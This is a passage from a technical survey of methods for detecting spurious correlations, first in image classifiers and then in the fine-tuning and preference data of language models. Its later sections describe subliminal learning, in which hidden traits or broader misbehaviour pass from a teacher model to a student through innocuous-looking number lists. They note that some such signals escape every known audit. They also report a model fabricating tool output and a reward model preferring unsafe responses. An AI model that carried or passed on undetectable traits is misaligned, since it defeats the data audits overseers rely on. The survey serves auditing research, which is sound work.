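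Creager and colleagues proved that this division is the right one if the reference model relies entirely on the spurious feature. Their guarantee doesn't cover a reference model that uses a mixture of core and spurious features. If the reference model relies on the core feature, EIIL will train the new model to ignore that feature. This is why EIIL failed on the digits whose label stood for colour. Standard training had learned colour because it was easy, so EIIL treated colour as spurious. JTT and Learning from Failure also depend on the assumption that the reference model relies on the spurious feature.

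### SPARE

JTT and EIIL pick out the examples that a model gets wrong. Yang and colleagues instead look at where its outputs cluster after the first epoch or two. Their theory treats each input as the sum of a core feature $v_c$, a spurious feature $v_s$ and random noise, with all the features perpendicular to each other. Early in training, a two-layer network behaves almost like a linear model. After $t$ steps, the two features push its output towards class $c$ by amounts proportional to

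$$t\,\lVert v_c\rVert^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad t\,\lVert v_s\rVert^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of examples in class $c$, and $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ are the numbers of examples with the spurious feature $s$ in class $c$ and in the other class $c'$.

In Waterbirds, 1,057 water birds and 184 land birds appear on water backgrounds, a difference of 873. Land backgrounds have 3,498 land birds and 56 water birds, a difference of 3,442. If the two backgrounds are equally prominent, a land background pushes the output towards "land bird" about four times as hard as a water background pushes it towards "water bird". The core feature affects all water birds' outputs equally, so these outputs split into two clusters according to the background.

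Yang and colleagues proved that almost all examples separate in this way if the spurious feature is prominent, the majority group is much larger than the minority, and the training set and network are large relative to the number of inputs.

What happens next depends on each feature's *noise-to-signal ratio*, $R=\sigma/\lVert v\rVert$, which is how much the feature varies between examples relative to its size. A single flat colour has a low ratio, while a bird's shape, which changes with pose and species, has a higher one. By the end of the linear phase, the core feature contributes at most about

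$$\frac{\sqrt2\,R_s}{R_c}$$

to the output on majority examples, where the target output is 1 or −1. If the spurious feature's ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, the limit is 0.14, so the spurious feature supplies nearly all of the output. Groups can separate at this stage even if they did not do so earlier.

Their method, SPARE ("separate early and resample"), clusters the outputs within each class. It chooses the number of clusters by the *silhouette score*, which compares how close each example is to its own cluster and to the next one. The final model then trains on examples drawn with a probability that depends on the inverse of their cluster's size. Yang and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies:

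| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 62.6% | 47.7% | 28.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 34.0% |
| EIIL | 83.5% | 81.7% | 50.6% |
| JTT | 83.1% | 81.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 91.6% | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO (true groups) | 89.9% | 88.9% | 75.2% |

SPARE was also fast because it doesn't enlarge the training set. On Waterbirds it took 1 hour 16 minutes, compared with 1 hour 12 minutes for standard training and just over 9 hours for JTT.

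On UrbanCars, methods that rely on errors tended to correct one spurious feature at the expense of the other. When JTT's first model trained for one epoch, the final model's accuracy dropped by 8.1 points when the background was unusual and 13.3 when the object was. With two epochs, the drops were 23.3 points for the background and 5.3 for the object. SPARE's were 5.3 and 3.1. The table's UrbanCars column is less certain than the others. Yang and colleagues calculated worst-group accuracy from drops like these, but the ones they list for SPARE imply 87.7%, not 76.9%. With either figure, SPARE leads the methods that don't use group labels.

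In CelebA, the groups that JTT and EIIL inferred mostly followed hair colour, which is the label, while SPARE's mostly followed gender. JTT's result is consistent with the large number of water birds in its error set.

SPARE can also find correlations that nobody planted. Yang and colleagues applied it to nine broad animal classes from ImageNet and noticed that the model often misclassified frogs as insects. One of SPARE's insect clusters consisted of pictures with green leaves. After resampling, accuracy on the frogs most affected rose from 80.8% to 92.3%. A person still had to look at the clusters to recognise the leaves.

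### When the first model makes no errors

A large network can fit its whole training set, as Sagawa and colleagues' network did on Waterbirds. JTT's error set would then be empty, leaving nothing to upweight. JTT avoids this by stopping early, but stopping too early fills the set with examples that the model has not learned yet. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when $T$ was between 40 and 60 epochs and worse when it was shorter or longer.

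Another solution is to make the first model too simple to memorise the exceptions. *FACTS* ("first amplify correlations and then slice"), by Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, does this with a very strong penalty on large weights. Such a penalty can lower worst-group accuracy, which is a failure in a finished model but useful in one meant to find affected examples.

FACTS was tested on a version of NICO++ in which each of six classes usually appeared in its own setting, such as birds on grass. An ordinary network's training accuracy differed by only 0.1 points between typical and bias-conflicting images. With the strong penalty, the gap was 23 points.

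FACTS chooses the penalty without group labels by picking the one that makes confidence in the correct label vary most within each class. A wide spread suggests that the model is confidently right about some images and confidently wrong about others. FACTS then clusters the images of each class by the biased model's outputs and by their CLIP embeddings, which are numerical summaries of what a picture shows. The clusters with the lowest accuracy are probably the bias-conflicting ones, and a captioning model can describe them. For birds, the descriptions included "water" and "sunset".

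Yenamandra and colleagues measured what share of the ten most typical images in a cluster belonged to the bias-conflicting group it best matched. On NICO++ with a 95% correlation, FACTS scored 62%, compared with 27% for Domino, an earlier method that clusters an ordinary model's errors. Both methods scored 100% on Waterbirds and 90% on CelebA. Clustering on the biased model's outputs alone gave 58% on NICO++, while clustering on CLIP alone gave 38%, so most of the benefit came from the biased model. FACTS assumes that no image has more than one spurious attribute, which is false in UrbanCars.

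Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, instead uses a model that has finished training. The method runs each training image through the model twice, once as it is and once blurred, and flags the image if the predicted label changes. Kumar's explanation is that the network classifies typical images by a shared rule but memorises the exceptions one by one, and memorised answers are fragile. On Waterbirds, the method flagged these shares of each group:

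| Group | Training images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Land birds over water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Water birds on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Water birds over water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

Of the 462 flagged images, 169 were bias-conflicting. Kumar divided each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrained the model with all four sets equally represented. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the same procedure used the true groups. Using the flags therefore achieved about 82% of the improvement from using the true groups, without requiring group labels or a choice of stopping epoch.

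This is a preliminary result from one run on one dataset, and Kumar did not test other amounts of blur. Blurring removes the details of a bird but leaves the colours of the background. The model's predictions may therefore change because it then relies on the background, not because it memorised the images. If so, the method would do badly on a spurious feature that blurring removes, such as a small watermark.

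### Mislabelled and difficult examples

A model can also have trouble classifying an example because its label is wrong or its core feature is hard to see. If someone labels a land bird on land "water bird", the first model will treat it like a real water bird on land. If 1% of Waterbirds images were mislabelled this way, there would be about 48 of them, nearly as many as the 56 real water birds on land. With $\lambda=100$, each mislabelled image that JTT selected would then appear 100 times per epoch.

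In *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, Chen (2022) found annotation errors among the examples that JTT upweights. Removing outliers before reweighting matched or beat JTT. On the nine animal classes from ImageNet, worst-group accuracy was 75.0% with JTT and 69.2% with EIIL, compared with 80.8% with standard training. Yang and colleagues attribute EIIL's result to the heavy weight it gives misclassified images, many of which are probably outliers or mislabelled.

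*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* tries to separate two kinds of difficulty. A common bird on an unusual background can get a higher difficulty score than an unusual bird on a typical background, because the background dominates early learning. The method first trains a biased model, giving more weight to the examples that are easiest for it. It then freezes this model and trains a second one, adding the logarithm of the biased model's predicted probabilities to the second model's outputs, so that the second model can reduce the loss only by learning what the biased model has not learned.

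Each example's total loss over the first run measures how hard its spurious feature is to learn, and its total loss over the second run measures the same for its core feature. Standard training on a tenth of the Waterbirds images, selected with both scores, improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33%. However, the scores don't distinguish a bird that is hard to classify from one that is mislabelled, because both would have a high loss in the second run.

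### Group labels in the tuning

*Just Train Twice* measures how much these methods gain from group labels in the validation data. The researchers chose the settings in two ways, by average accuracy on the validation set and by worst-group accuracy. The resulting worst-group accuracies on the test set were:

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
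|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |

When tuned without group labels, both methods did worse than standard training tuned with them (72.6% and 47.2%). Tuning for average accuracy favours longer training and weaker penalties, so the first model memorises the exceptions it was meant to identify. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, 2021) likewise found that group information matters more for choosing between models than for training them.

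A small number of labels may be enough. JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with only 119 annotated validation images, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many. The greater difficulty is that someone must know the spurious feature before annotating any images, and a developer who knows it could also test for it directly.

SPARE relies less on group labels but still uses them in some cases. On the standard test sets, Yang and colleagues chose the epoch at which its clusters best matched the annotated validation groups. On CelebA, they also clustered the outputs of an earlier layer of the network because this gave better worst-group accuracy. Their theory narrows the choice of epoch to the first few. On the ImageNet animals, they found the spurious correlation with leaves without group labels.

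### Weak spurious signals

Sorting examples by difficulty helps find the affected ones only if the spurious feature changes how difficult they are. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) trained a network to tell men from women in CelebA pictures where some of the men wore glasses but none of the women did. The network learned to associate glasses with men. Even when half the men wore glasses, the network's errors early in training did not indicate which pictures had glasses in them.

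They found the same with small photographs of objects, after drawing a line through randomly chosen images of one class. When the line was prominent, nearly all the marked images were in the easier half of the training set. When test images from another class had the line, the network assigned 58.0% of them to the marked class. When the line was only slightly easier to learn than the object, the marked images were spread evenly across the range of difficulty. The network still made this mistake on 13.8% of the test images.

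Mulchandani and Kim traced such mistakes to a few examples whose core feature is hard to learn. They removed every pair with a negation word from MNLI, leaving 191,504, and then added "never" to just 100 contradictions. They tested the model on pairs with other labels that also contained "never":

| Training pairs given the word "never" | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.4% |
| The 100 easiest contradictions | 55.2% |
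| The 100 hardest contradictions | 1.0% |

A spurious feature may be the quickest way for the model to reduce the loss on an example whose core feature is hard to learn. It helps little when the core feature is easy, because the model soon gets the example right without it.

To remedy this, Mulchandani and Kim delete the same share of the hardest examples from every class and train a new model on the rest. They measure difficulty early in training by the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct answer, a score from *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021). Deleting these examples improved accuracy on women with glasses, although the method used no information about who wore glasses. In a related test, deleting only the hardest tenth of the men with glasses helped considerably, while deleting the easiest 97% of them did not.

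Deleting the hardest examples is the opposite of what JTT does. In Waterbirds, the hardest images include many of the water birds on land, so deleting them would strengthen the spurious correlation. Mulchandani and Kim therefore use group labels when the spurious signal is strong, and delete the hardest examples only from groups in which the spurious feature matches the label. This gave worst-group accuracies of 90.9% on Waterbirds and 75.9% on MNLI, compared with 74.8% and 65.9% for standard training. The results for glasses did not depend on group labels.

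A developer without annotations has to decide whether to upweight the hard examples or delete them, and the wrong choice could make the bias worse. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found in *DRoP* that existing data pruning methods can produce highly biased classifiers. Distinct clusters in the early outputs would point to a strong spurious signal, but their absence could mean either a weak signal or none.

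Deleting examples after a model has trained on them may not help. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that networks trained on three datasets relied on a rare spurious pattern about as much as before after 70 more epochs without the examples that contained it. Mulchandani and Kim avoid this problem by training the final model from scratch.

A spurious feature that can't be detected in single examples can be obvious across the whole dataset. In the MNLI experiment, "never" occurred 100 times, always in a contradiction, although only 30% of the pairs were contradictions. The z-statistic for "never" is about 15, so a simple word count would have found this correlation before any training.

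## Inspecting the post-training data of language models

Counting how often "never" occurs in contradictions works because every pair in MNLI has a label. Such labels are rare in the data for *post-training*, the stage that turns a language model into an assistant after it has learned to predict ordinary text. These data are mainly fine-tuning sets and preference pairs. A *fine-tuning set* contains prompts with responses for the model to imitate. A *preference pair* is two responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person chose. Developers often use these choices to train a *reward model*, which scores responses to guide the language model's further training.

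The label in a preference pair is the choice between responses, so a spurious correlation links a response feature, such as bullet points, to being chosen. In a fine-tuning set, the label is in effect a behaviour, such as refusing, writing code or correcting the user, and a spurious correlation links a feature of the prompt to that behaviour. The dataset has no column for these behaviours, so an auditor has to work out what the labels are before testing which features correlate with them.

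### Features that predict a choice

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, present a method, WIMHF, that explains preference pairs without a prepared list of features. An embedding model first converts each response into a list of numbers that summarises its content. WIMHF subtracts the numbers for response B from those for response A:

$$e_\Delta=e_{r_A}-e_{r_B}$$

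Whatever the two responses share, such as their topic, largely cancels out in $e_\Delta$. People can't interpret the individual numbers in $e_\Delta$, so WIMHF trains a *sparse autoencoder* on them, a small network that learns to reconstruct its input from a few active features. It has 32 features, of which about four are active for any one pair. Because so few are active at once, each tends to represent one recognisable difference between responses.

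A language model then reads five pairs of responses in which a feature is strong, and describes what distinguishes the responses. To check the description, a second language model uses it to mark which response in each of 300 other pairs shows more of the feature. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's actual values after a Bonferroni correction.

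None of this uses the choices yet. The features show what a dataset could measure at all: if both responses always refuse or both always comply, the choices can't reveal anything about refusals. The last step is a logistic regression for each feature $z_j$:

$$\Pr(y=1)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell_\Delta)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the annotator chose response A, $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. People often choose longer responses, so including $\ell_\Delta$ keeps a feature from getting credit merely because it makes responses longer. Movva and colleagues add in the version they published in 2026 that features that stand for length appear among the results without this control.

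To see how much the 32 features miss, Movva and colleagues used them together to predict the choices. The AUC averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model that read the full text. The features therefore account for about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and a spurious correlation could lie in the remaining third. In one dataset, annotators had also written down their reasons, and at least one active feature matched the reason in 60.4% of pairs, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random.

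These are some of the links they found:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |

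LMArena is a website where visitors compare chatbots, and the other two are collections of paid annotators' choices. The refusal penalty was the largest effect in LMArena. In the pairs where the feature was strongest, Movva and colleagues found that one response had rightly refused a toxic request and the other was often unsafe. The visitors really did prefer the unsafe response, so the link between refusing and losing is spurious only because most developers want a model that refuses such requests. The preference is reversed in HH-RLHF, so mixing the two datasets gives the model contradictory signals.

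The examples suggest that annotators penalised sustainability because responses brought it up when the prompt had nothing to do with it. Hostility to the subject is unlikely to be the main reason, since three-quarters of the Community Alignment annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise the subject everywhere, including when a user asks about it. WIMHF can't separate relevant mentions from irrelevant ones on its own, because it gives each feature one coefficient for all prompts. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, since text embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is right. The method is therefore not suited to finding, for example, that annotators choose confident wrong answers in mathematics.

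Movva and colleagues caution that these features may not cause people's choices, but add that a model can learn them anyway. For example, annotators might choose answers for their thoroughness, and thorough answers might tend to have headings. A reward model trained on those choices could then reward headings, but only testing the model can show whether it does.

### Reversing the choices

Movva and colleagues ran one such test on refusals. They took up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the chosen and rejected responses, and trained a reward model on the result. Accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing scores 25%. Performance on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change measurably.

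A score of 8.9% is so far below chance that the original reward model must have learned to prefer unsafe responses. The improvement is harder to interpret, because swapping the labels both removed 1,000 examples of the bad preference and added 1,000 examples of the good one. Deleting the pairs instead would have shown how much of the improvement came from removing the correlation. The corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the experiment didn't include training a chatbot on the reward model's scores.

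An earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, prompts a language model to propose the principles behind the choices. Movva and colleagues report that it missed the unsafe preferences in LMArena, and that WIMHF found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences.

### Unexpected links between prompts and responses

A fine-tuning set has no rejected responses to subtract, so Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, look for features of prompts that correlate with features of responses. They use an existing sparse autoencoder trained on the internal activations of a large language model, Llama 3.3 70B. The autoencoder comes with descriptions of 61,521 features, such as "mentions of dogs". Llama only reads the text, so the method can be used to audit data that a different model wrote or will train on.

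For each text, Jiang and colleagues record which features become active anywhere in it. They then score every pair of features by *normalised pointwise mutual information*:

$$NPMI(i,j)=\frac{PMI(i,j)}{-\log_2 p(i,j)}$$

The score is 1 if two features always occur together and 0 if they are independent. With 61,521 features each for prompts and responses, there are about 3.8 billion possible pairs. Many high-scoring pairs are obvious, such as "dog" with "pet", so Jiang and colleagues discard pairs whose descriptions have similar meanings. As with ordinary PMI, rare features can score high by chance, so a person or a language model has to check the remaining pairs.

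To test their method, researchers hid ten texts with planted correlations, such as Croatian writing full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The method recovered the planted correlations. A language model that read the texts and listed correlations was unreliable, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts.

They then examined the fine-tuning set of Tulu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, which published the training data. In a sample of 10,000 examples, prompts with mathematics, lists or LaTeX (a notation for typesetting formulas) tended to have responses with "hope" in them. This was because many solutions ended with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that came from a formatting instruction to the model that had generated the data.

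Jiang and colleagues next tested whether Tulu 3 had learned the phrase. They wrote new prompts that varied five features found in the affected examples. The model used the phrase when a problem had several parts and involved a character. It also used the phrase in some programming problems, although the original examples were mathematical. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a different assistant from the same model family, never used it.

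### Working back from a behaviour to its data

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, first noticed the same phrase in Tulu 3's answers, then searched the data for it. They found the correlation in more than 100,000 of the roughly 940,000 training examples, and 93% of responses to two-part problems contained the phrase. They then trained models on versions of the data with the phrase left in or removed. Models fine-tuned without the phrase never produced it. As the researchers added more two-part problems without the phrase, the models used it less often.

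A correlation that covers a tenth of the data is easy to find by sampling, but many of the others that Murray and colleagues traced are much smaller. Tulu 3 learned to reject false claims about inventions from about 250 examples, and a random sample of 10,000 would contain two or three of them. The main advantage of starting from a model's behaviour is that a fault can lead researchers to a few hundred examples that a search of the data would probably miss.

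Murray and colleagues call the problem "chunky" post-training because developers assemble the data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. The model can learn to treat differences between the chunks, such as their formatting or vocabulary, as cues for the behaviour. Their search tool, SURF, starts from a written description of a fault, such as contradicting a user who is right. A language model writes several hundred prompts, each combining up to five attributes from a long list, such as "the query is in Russian". The model under test answers them, and a third model scores each answer for the fault. Attributes from the prompts with the highest-scoring answers become more likely in the next round.

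SURF needs no access to a model's data or internal activations, so Murray and colleagues could also run it on commercial models from 2025. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. It denied that 2+5=7 in all 20 tries when asked "Is 2+5=7?", but in none of 20 when asked "Isn't 2+5=7?". These models' training data are not public, so nobody outside the companies can trace the cause.

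For Tulu 3, a second tool called TURF does the tracing. A language model first writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response. TURF groups the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same thing. Given a faulty answer, it then works as follows:

1. Pick out the features of the answer that make it faulty.
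2. Find the 1,000 descriptions of training responses that most resemble such a feature.
3. Count which clusters occur most often among the prompts of those examples.
4. Report the feature of the faulty prompt whose cluster has the highest count.

Tulu 3 sometimes answered with unwanted code when a prompt used elaborate words. TURF traced this to formal vocabulary, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of them are in a single programming dataset. The count of 831 can mislead, however, because TURF doesn't compare it with how common the cluster is in the whole dataset. A feature that most prompts share would get a high count whatever the behaviour.

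Experiments on the model provide better evidence. In one of Tulu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets, and 65% of responses use a Python tool for algebra. Tulu 3 can't run that tool, so it makes up the output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to new mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model's use of the tool rose by 50% and its accuracy fell. The effect persisted after a later stage of training that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems.

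### Removing and balancing the examples

Murray and colleagues used the invention questions to test a suspected cause by changing the data. In the training set, someone asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response is that he did not. Tulu 3 learned to give the same kind of answer to true claims. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

A series of models was trained with different numbers of examples that reject false claims and examples that accept true ones. Removing the rejections or adding acceptances made the models deny fewer true claims. All the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so the correction did little harm to the behaviour the examples were meant to teach.

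The rejections belong to a larger chunk of about 11,000 examples that teach the model to push back against users. Models trained without this chunk denied true claims less often, even when the invention examples stayed in. An auditor who examines only the invention examples would underestimate the problem, because chunks with different subjects can reinforce the same behaviour.

These experiments cover only the fine-tuning stage. Murray and colleagues followed several learned behaviours through Tulu 3's later training stages. Some grew stronger and others weaker, in ways the researchers could not predict, but the behaviours generally did not disappear.

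### Forecasting behaviour without training

Tracing a fault requires a model that already has it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, set out to predict unwanted behaviour before any training, a task they call Data2Behavior. They run every training example through the untrained model (one that has not yet seen these data) and average its internal activations at the last token, which is a word or part of a word. For layer $l$ and $n$ examples, this gives a "signature" of the dataset:

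$$h_f^{(l)}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i^{(l,T)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l,T)}$ is the activation for example $i$ at its last token $T$. They then ask the same model a test question, such as what its favourite animal is, and add the signature to its activations $a^{(l)}$ while it answers:

$$\tilde a^{(l)}=a^{(l)}+\alpha\,h_f^{(l)}$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how strongly the signature affects the model. The forecast is the share of answers that show the unwanted behaviour, such as naming a panda. The model's weights never change, and in most comparisons the whole procedure took a tenth to a quarter of the computing time that fine-tuning needs.

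Wang and colleagues tested this on data from models that had instructions to love pandas, Ronald Reagan, New York City or the United Kingdom. They had screened out every example with a visible connection to the subject. Searching for keywords found nothing, and neither did GPT-4o, even though its prompt explained that the data might carry hidden preferences. The table shows how often each model named the subject as its favourite:

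| Model | Subject | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Panda | 1.6% | 23.2% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | New York City | 15.2% | 38.6% | 17.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Panda | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
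| Gemma-3-12B | New York City | 2.6% | 3.6% | 4.2% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom on Qwen3-14B are close to the actual increases. But the method predicted almost the same increase for Reagan as for pandas, about 12 points, when the actual increases were 89 points for Reagan and 17 for pandas. A developer could not have told from the forecasts that the Reagan dataset would have a much larger effect on the model.

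The preference for New York City was forecast to rise, but it fell. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on ordinary data without a planted preference had a similar effect, reducing its preference for New York from 75.8% to 0.8%. The fall therefore seems to come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the New York data. There is no obvious way to predict this without training the model.

### Choosing the scaling coefficient

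The forecast depends heavily on $\alpha$, but the formula does not connect $\alpha$ to the learning rate or the number of passes through the data. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and report selecting "the best result". If that meant the value closest to the outcome, the forecast would use the answer it is supposed to predict. A rule in their appendix avoids this by choosing the largest $\alpha$ at which the model still writes coherently and shows as much of the hidden behaviour as possible.

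This rule favours forecasts of an increase. A coefficient of zero reproduces the untrained model, so searching for the coefficient that expresses a preference most strongly should rarely give a weaker preference than the untrained model's. The planted preferences were also meant to increase, so it is less impressive that most forecasts had the right direction.

The largest usable coefficient is not always the most accurate. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 100 harmless instructions unrelated to safety, and its rate of unsafe answers to prompts designed to elicit them rose from 40.75% to 44.85%. The forecast was 46.90% with $\alpha=1$ and 52.10% with $\alpha=2$, which is the figure they reported. With $\alpha=3$, the forecast was 1.10% and the model no longer wrote sensibly.

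For a second set of 100 instructions, which did mention safety, subtracting the signature raised the unsafe rate about as much (to 48.00%) as adding it did (to 47.25%). Part of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the model's activations, regardless of what the data contain. The Reagan results are more convincing, because the model named Reagan more often when the signature was added and less often when it was subtracted.

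Wang and colleagues also record predicted changes below a threshold as 0%, meaning no prediction, and the threshold differs between models and tasks. With this rule, the method raised no false alarms on four sets of ordinary data. Every example in the biased sets came from a biased model, and Wang and colleagues leave mixtures with ordinary data to future work. If only 1% of the examples carried the preference, averaging would shrink its contribution to the signature about a hundredfold.

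### Forecasts from persona vectors

An earlier forecasting method starts from a named trait instead of the whole dataset. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues had a model write responses with and without a trait such as sycophancy, and took the difference between the average activations. This gives a direction $v$ in the model's activations that stands for the trait. To forecast the effect of a dataset, they compare each training response $y_i$ with the response $y_i'$ that the model would itself have given to the same prompt $x_i$:

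$$\Delta P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[a(x_i,y_i)-a(x_i,y_i')\right]\cdot v$$

Training responses that lie further along the direction than the model's own responses are likely to increase the trait. Chen and colleagues found that this difference correlated with how strongly models showed the trait after training.

Subtracting the model's own response removes much of what all answers to the prompt would share. The Data2Behavior signature keeps all of this, so it also reflects, for example, that the data are lists of numbers. The persona-vector forecast can also be calculated for single examples, which lets a developer remove the worst ones, but someone has to think of the trait first. Data2Behavior needs no trait to build its signature, but it does need a test question, and asking about favourite animals won't reveal a preference for a politician. Wang and colleagues did not compare their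 method with persona vectors.

Other researchers use the same directions to measure how a model has changed after training, rather than to predict the change beforehand. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), for instance, measures shifts along seven traits, including sycophancy, apathy and humour.

### Hidden signals in lists of numbers

The panda data are an example of a puzzling effect called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a "teacher" model that was given a preference for owls and then generated sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Broader misbehaviour can pass between models in the same way. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model. Nature Asia, reporting on the journal version of the study, notes that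 the mechanism is still unclear and that a preference for an animal is a simple trait.

This is a serious problem for any method that relies on readable features. WIMHF, Jiang and colleagues' search and TURF all describe the data in words before testing anything. A complete and accurate description of the owl data would say that they are lists of numbers below 1,000, which would give an auditor no reason for suspicion. The signal also depends on which model is trained on the data, so inspecting the data without considering that model can't establish whether they are safe.

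In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested whether the link between animals and numbers depends on meaning. For example, a model with a preference for cats might write more nines because cats have nine lives. If the link depends on meaning, adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student should weaken it. Instead, the noise made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. They conclude that the link comes mainly from accidental connections that teacher and student share.

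They also looked for the signal before training, and their results count against both forecasting methods. In one set of data, the teachers' preference for an animal came from a vector added to their activations. They compared the untrained model's average activations on these data with those on ordinary number lists. The difference did not correlate with the direction for the animal, and this correlation is close to what a persona-vector forecast measures. Adding the difference to the model's activations, much as Data2Behavior does, did not produce a coherent preference either. Gradients, which indicate how training would change the model, did correlate with the right direction in these data, clearly in one model and weakly in the other. When the teacher's preference came from a written instruction, neither activations nor gradients revealed it.

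Wang and colleagues report the opposite for activations. In two models, activations pointed more towards "New York City" on their New York data than on ordinary data, especially late in each text. Both results could be correct, because the models and datasets differ. Hadley and Gultepe used only number lists and small models. Responses to a wider range of prompts may retain faint traces of meaning that number lists do not.

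### Recovering the hidden instruction

A readable answer may still be possible if an auditor looks for the instruction that produced the data instead of a feature of the data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, start from the fact that the teacher was an ordinary model with a written instruction $s^*$, such as "You love cats". They prove that, with enough unfiltered data, no other instruction makes the responses more probable. In principle, an auditor can therefore recover it by solving

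$$\min_s\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x,s)\right]$$

where $p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x,s)$ is the probability that the untrained model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ under instruction $s$.

Searching all possible sentences is impractical, so their method, SALVE, first optimises a *soft prompt*, a set of 128 vectors that replace the instruction and need not correspond to any words. The researchers then ask the model to repeat its instructions, which makes it put the vectors into words. SALVE builds the answer sentence by sentence and keeps the versions that best predict a batch of the training data.

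The recovered instruction named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists. A related method that also puts soft prompts into words succeeded in 17. Seven other prompt-search methods never succeeded, and most of those that fitted the data well produced gibberish.

SALVE also found the animal in data that had almost no effect on students trained in the usual way. This would be a false alarm if SALVE were used to predict the effect of that training. But when Hu and colleagues trained only the part of the student that represents individual words, models that had seemed unaffected developed the preference. The data had contained the signal, and whether a student learned it depended on how it was trained.

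The method also works on preference pairs. Hu and colleagues used an existing technique to select, from 740,000 real pairs, 25,000 whose choices fitted an instruction to be sycophantic or malevolent. In earlier work, pairs selected this way had looked unrelated to the instruction. For nearly all of the five models, at least one of three runs recovered a prompt that revealed the trait, while randomly chosen pairs almost always gave generic prompts. The wording can be unreliable, and one sycophantic prompt included an irrelevant warning about carbohydrates. All of these datasets also had a deliberately planted effect. A single prompt may describe only the strongest effect when a dataset has several.

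An auditor who already suspects a particular bias can use a simpler test from *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026), which checks whether the data become more probable when the model is given an instruction with that bias. The test works best when the model that generated the data also scores it, because a model from another family gives false positives even on neutral data. Knowing the teacher's trait may not be enough, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that number lists can also increase related traits.

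Some hidden signals may escape every known check. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes preferences for particular words that an auditor can't screen for before training but can find in the finished model. It also describes a hidden behaviour that none of the researchers' tests detected, before or after training.

The signal can be in the scores rather than the text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model with a hidden trait scores each of a student model's responses. The student trains only on its own responses but still picks up the trait.

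## Measuring reliance on a suspected feature and removing it

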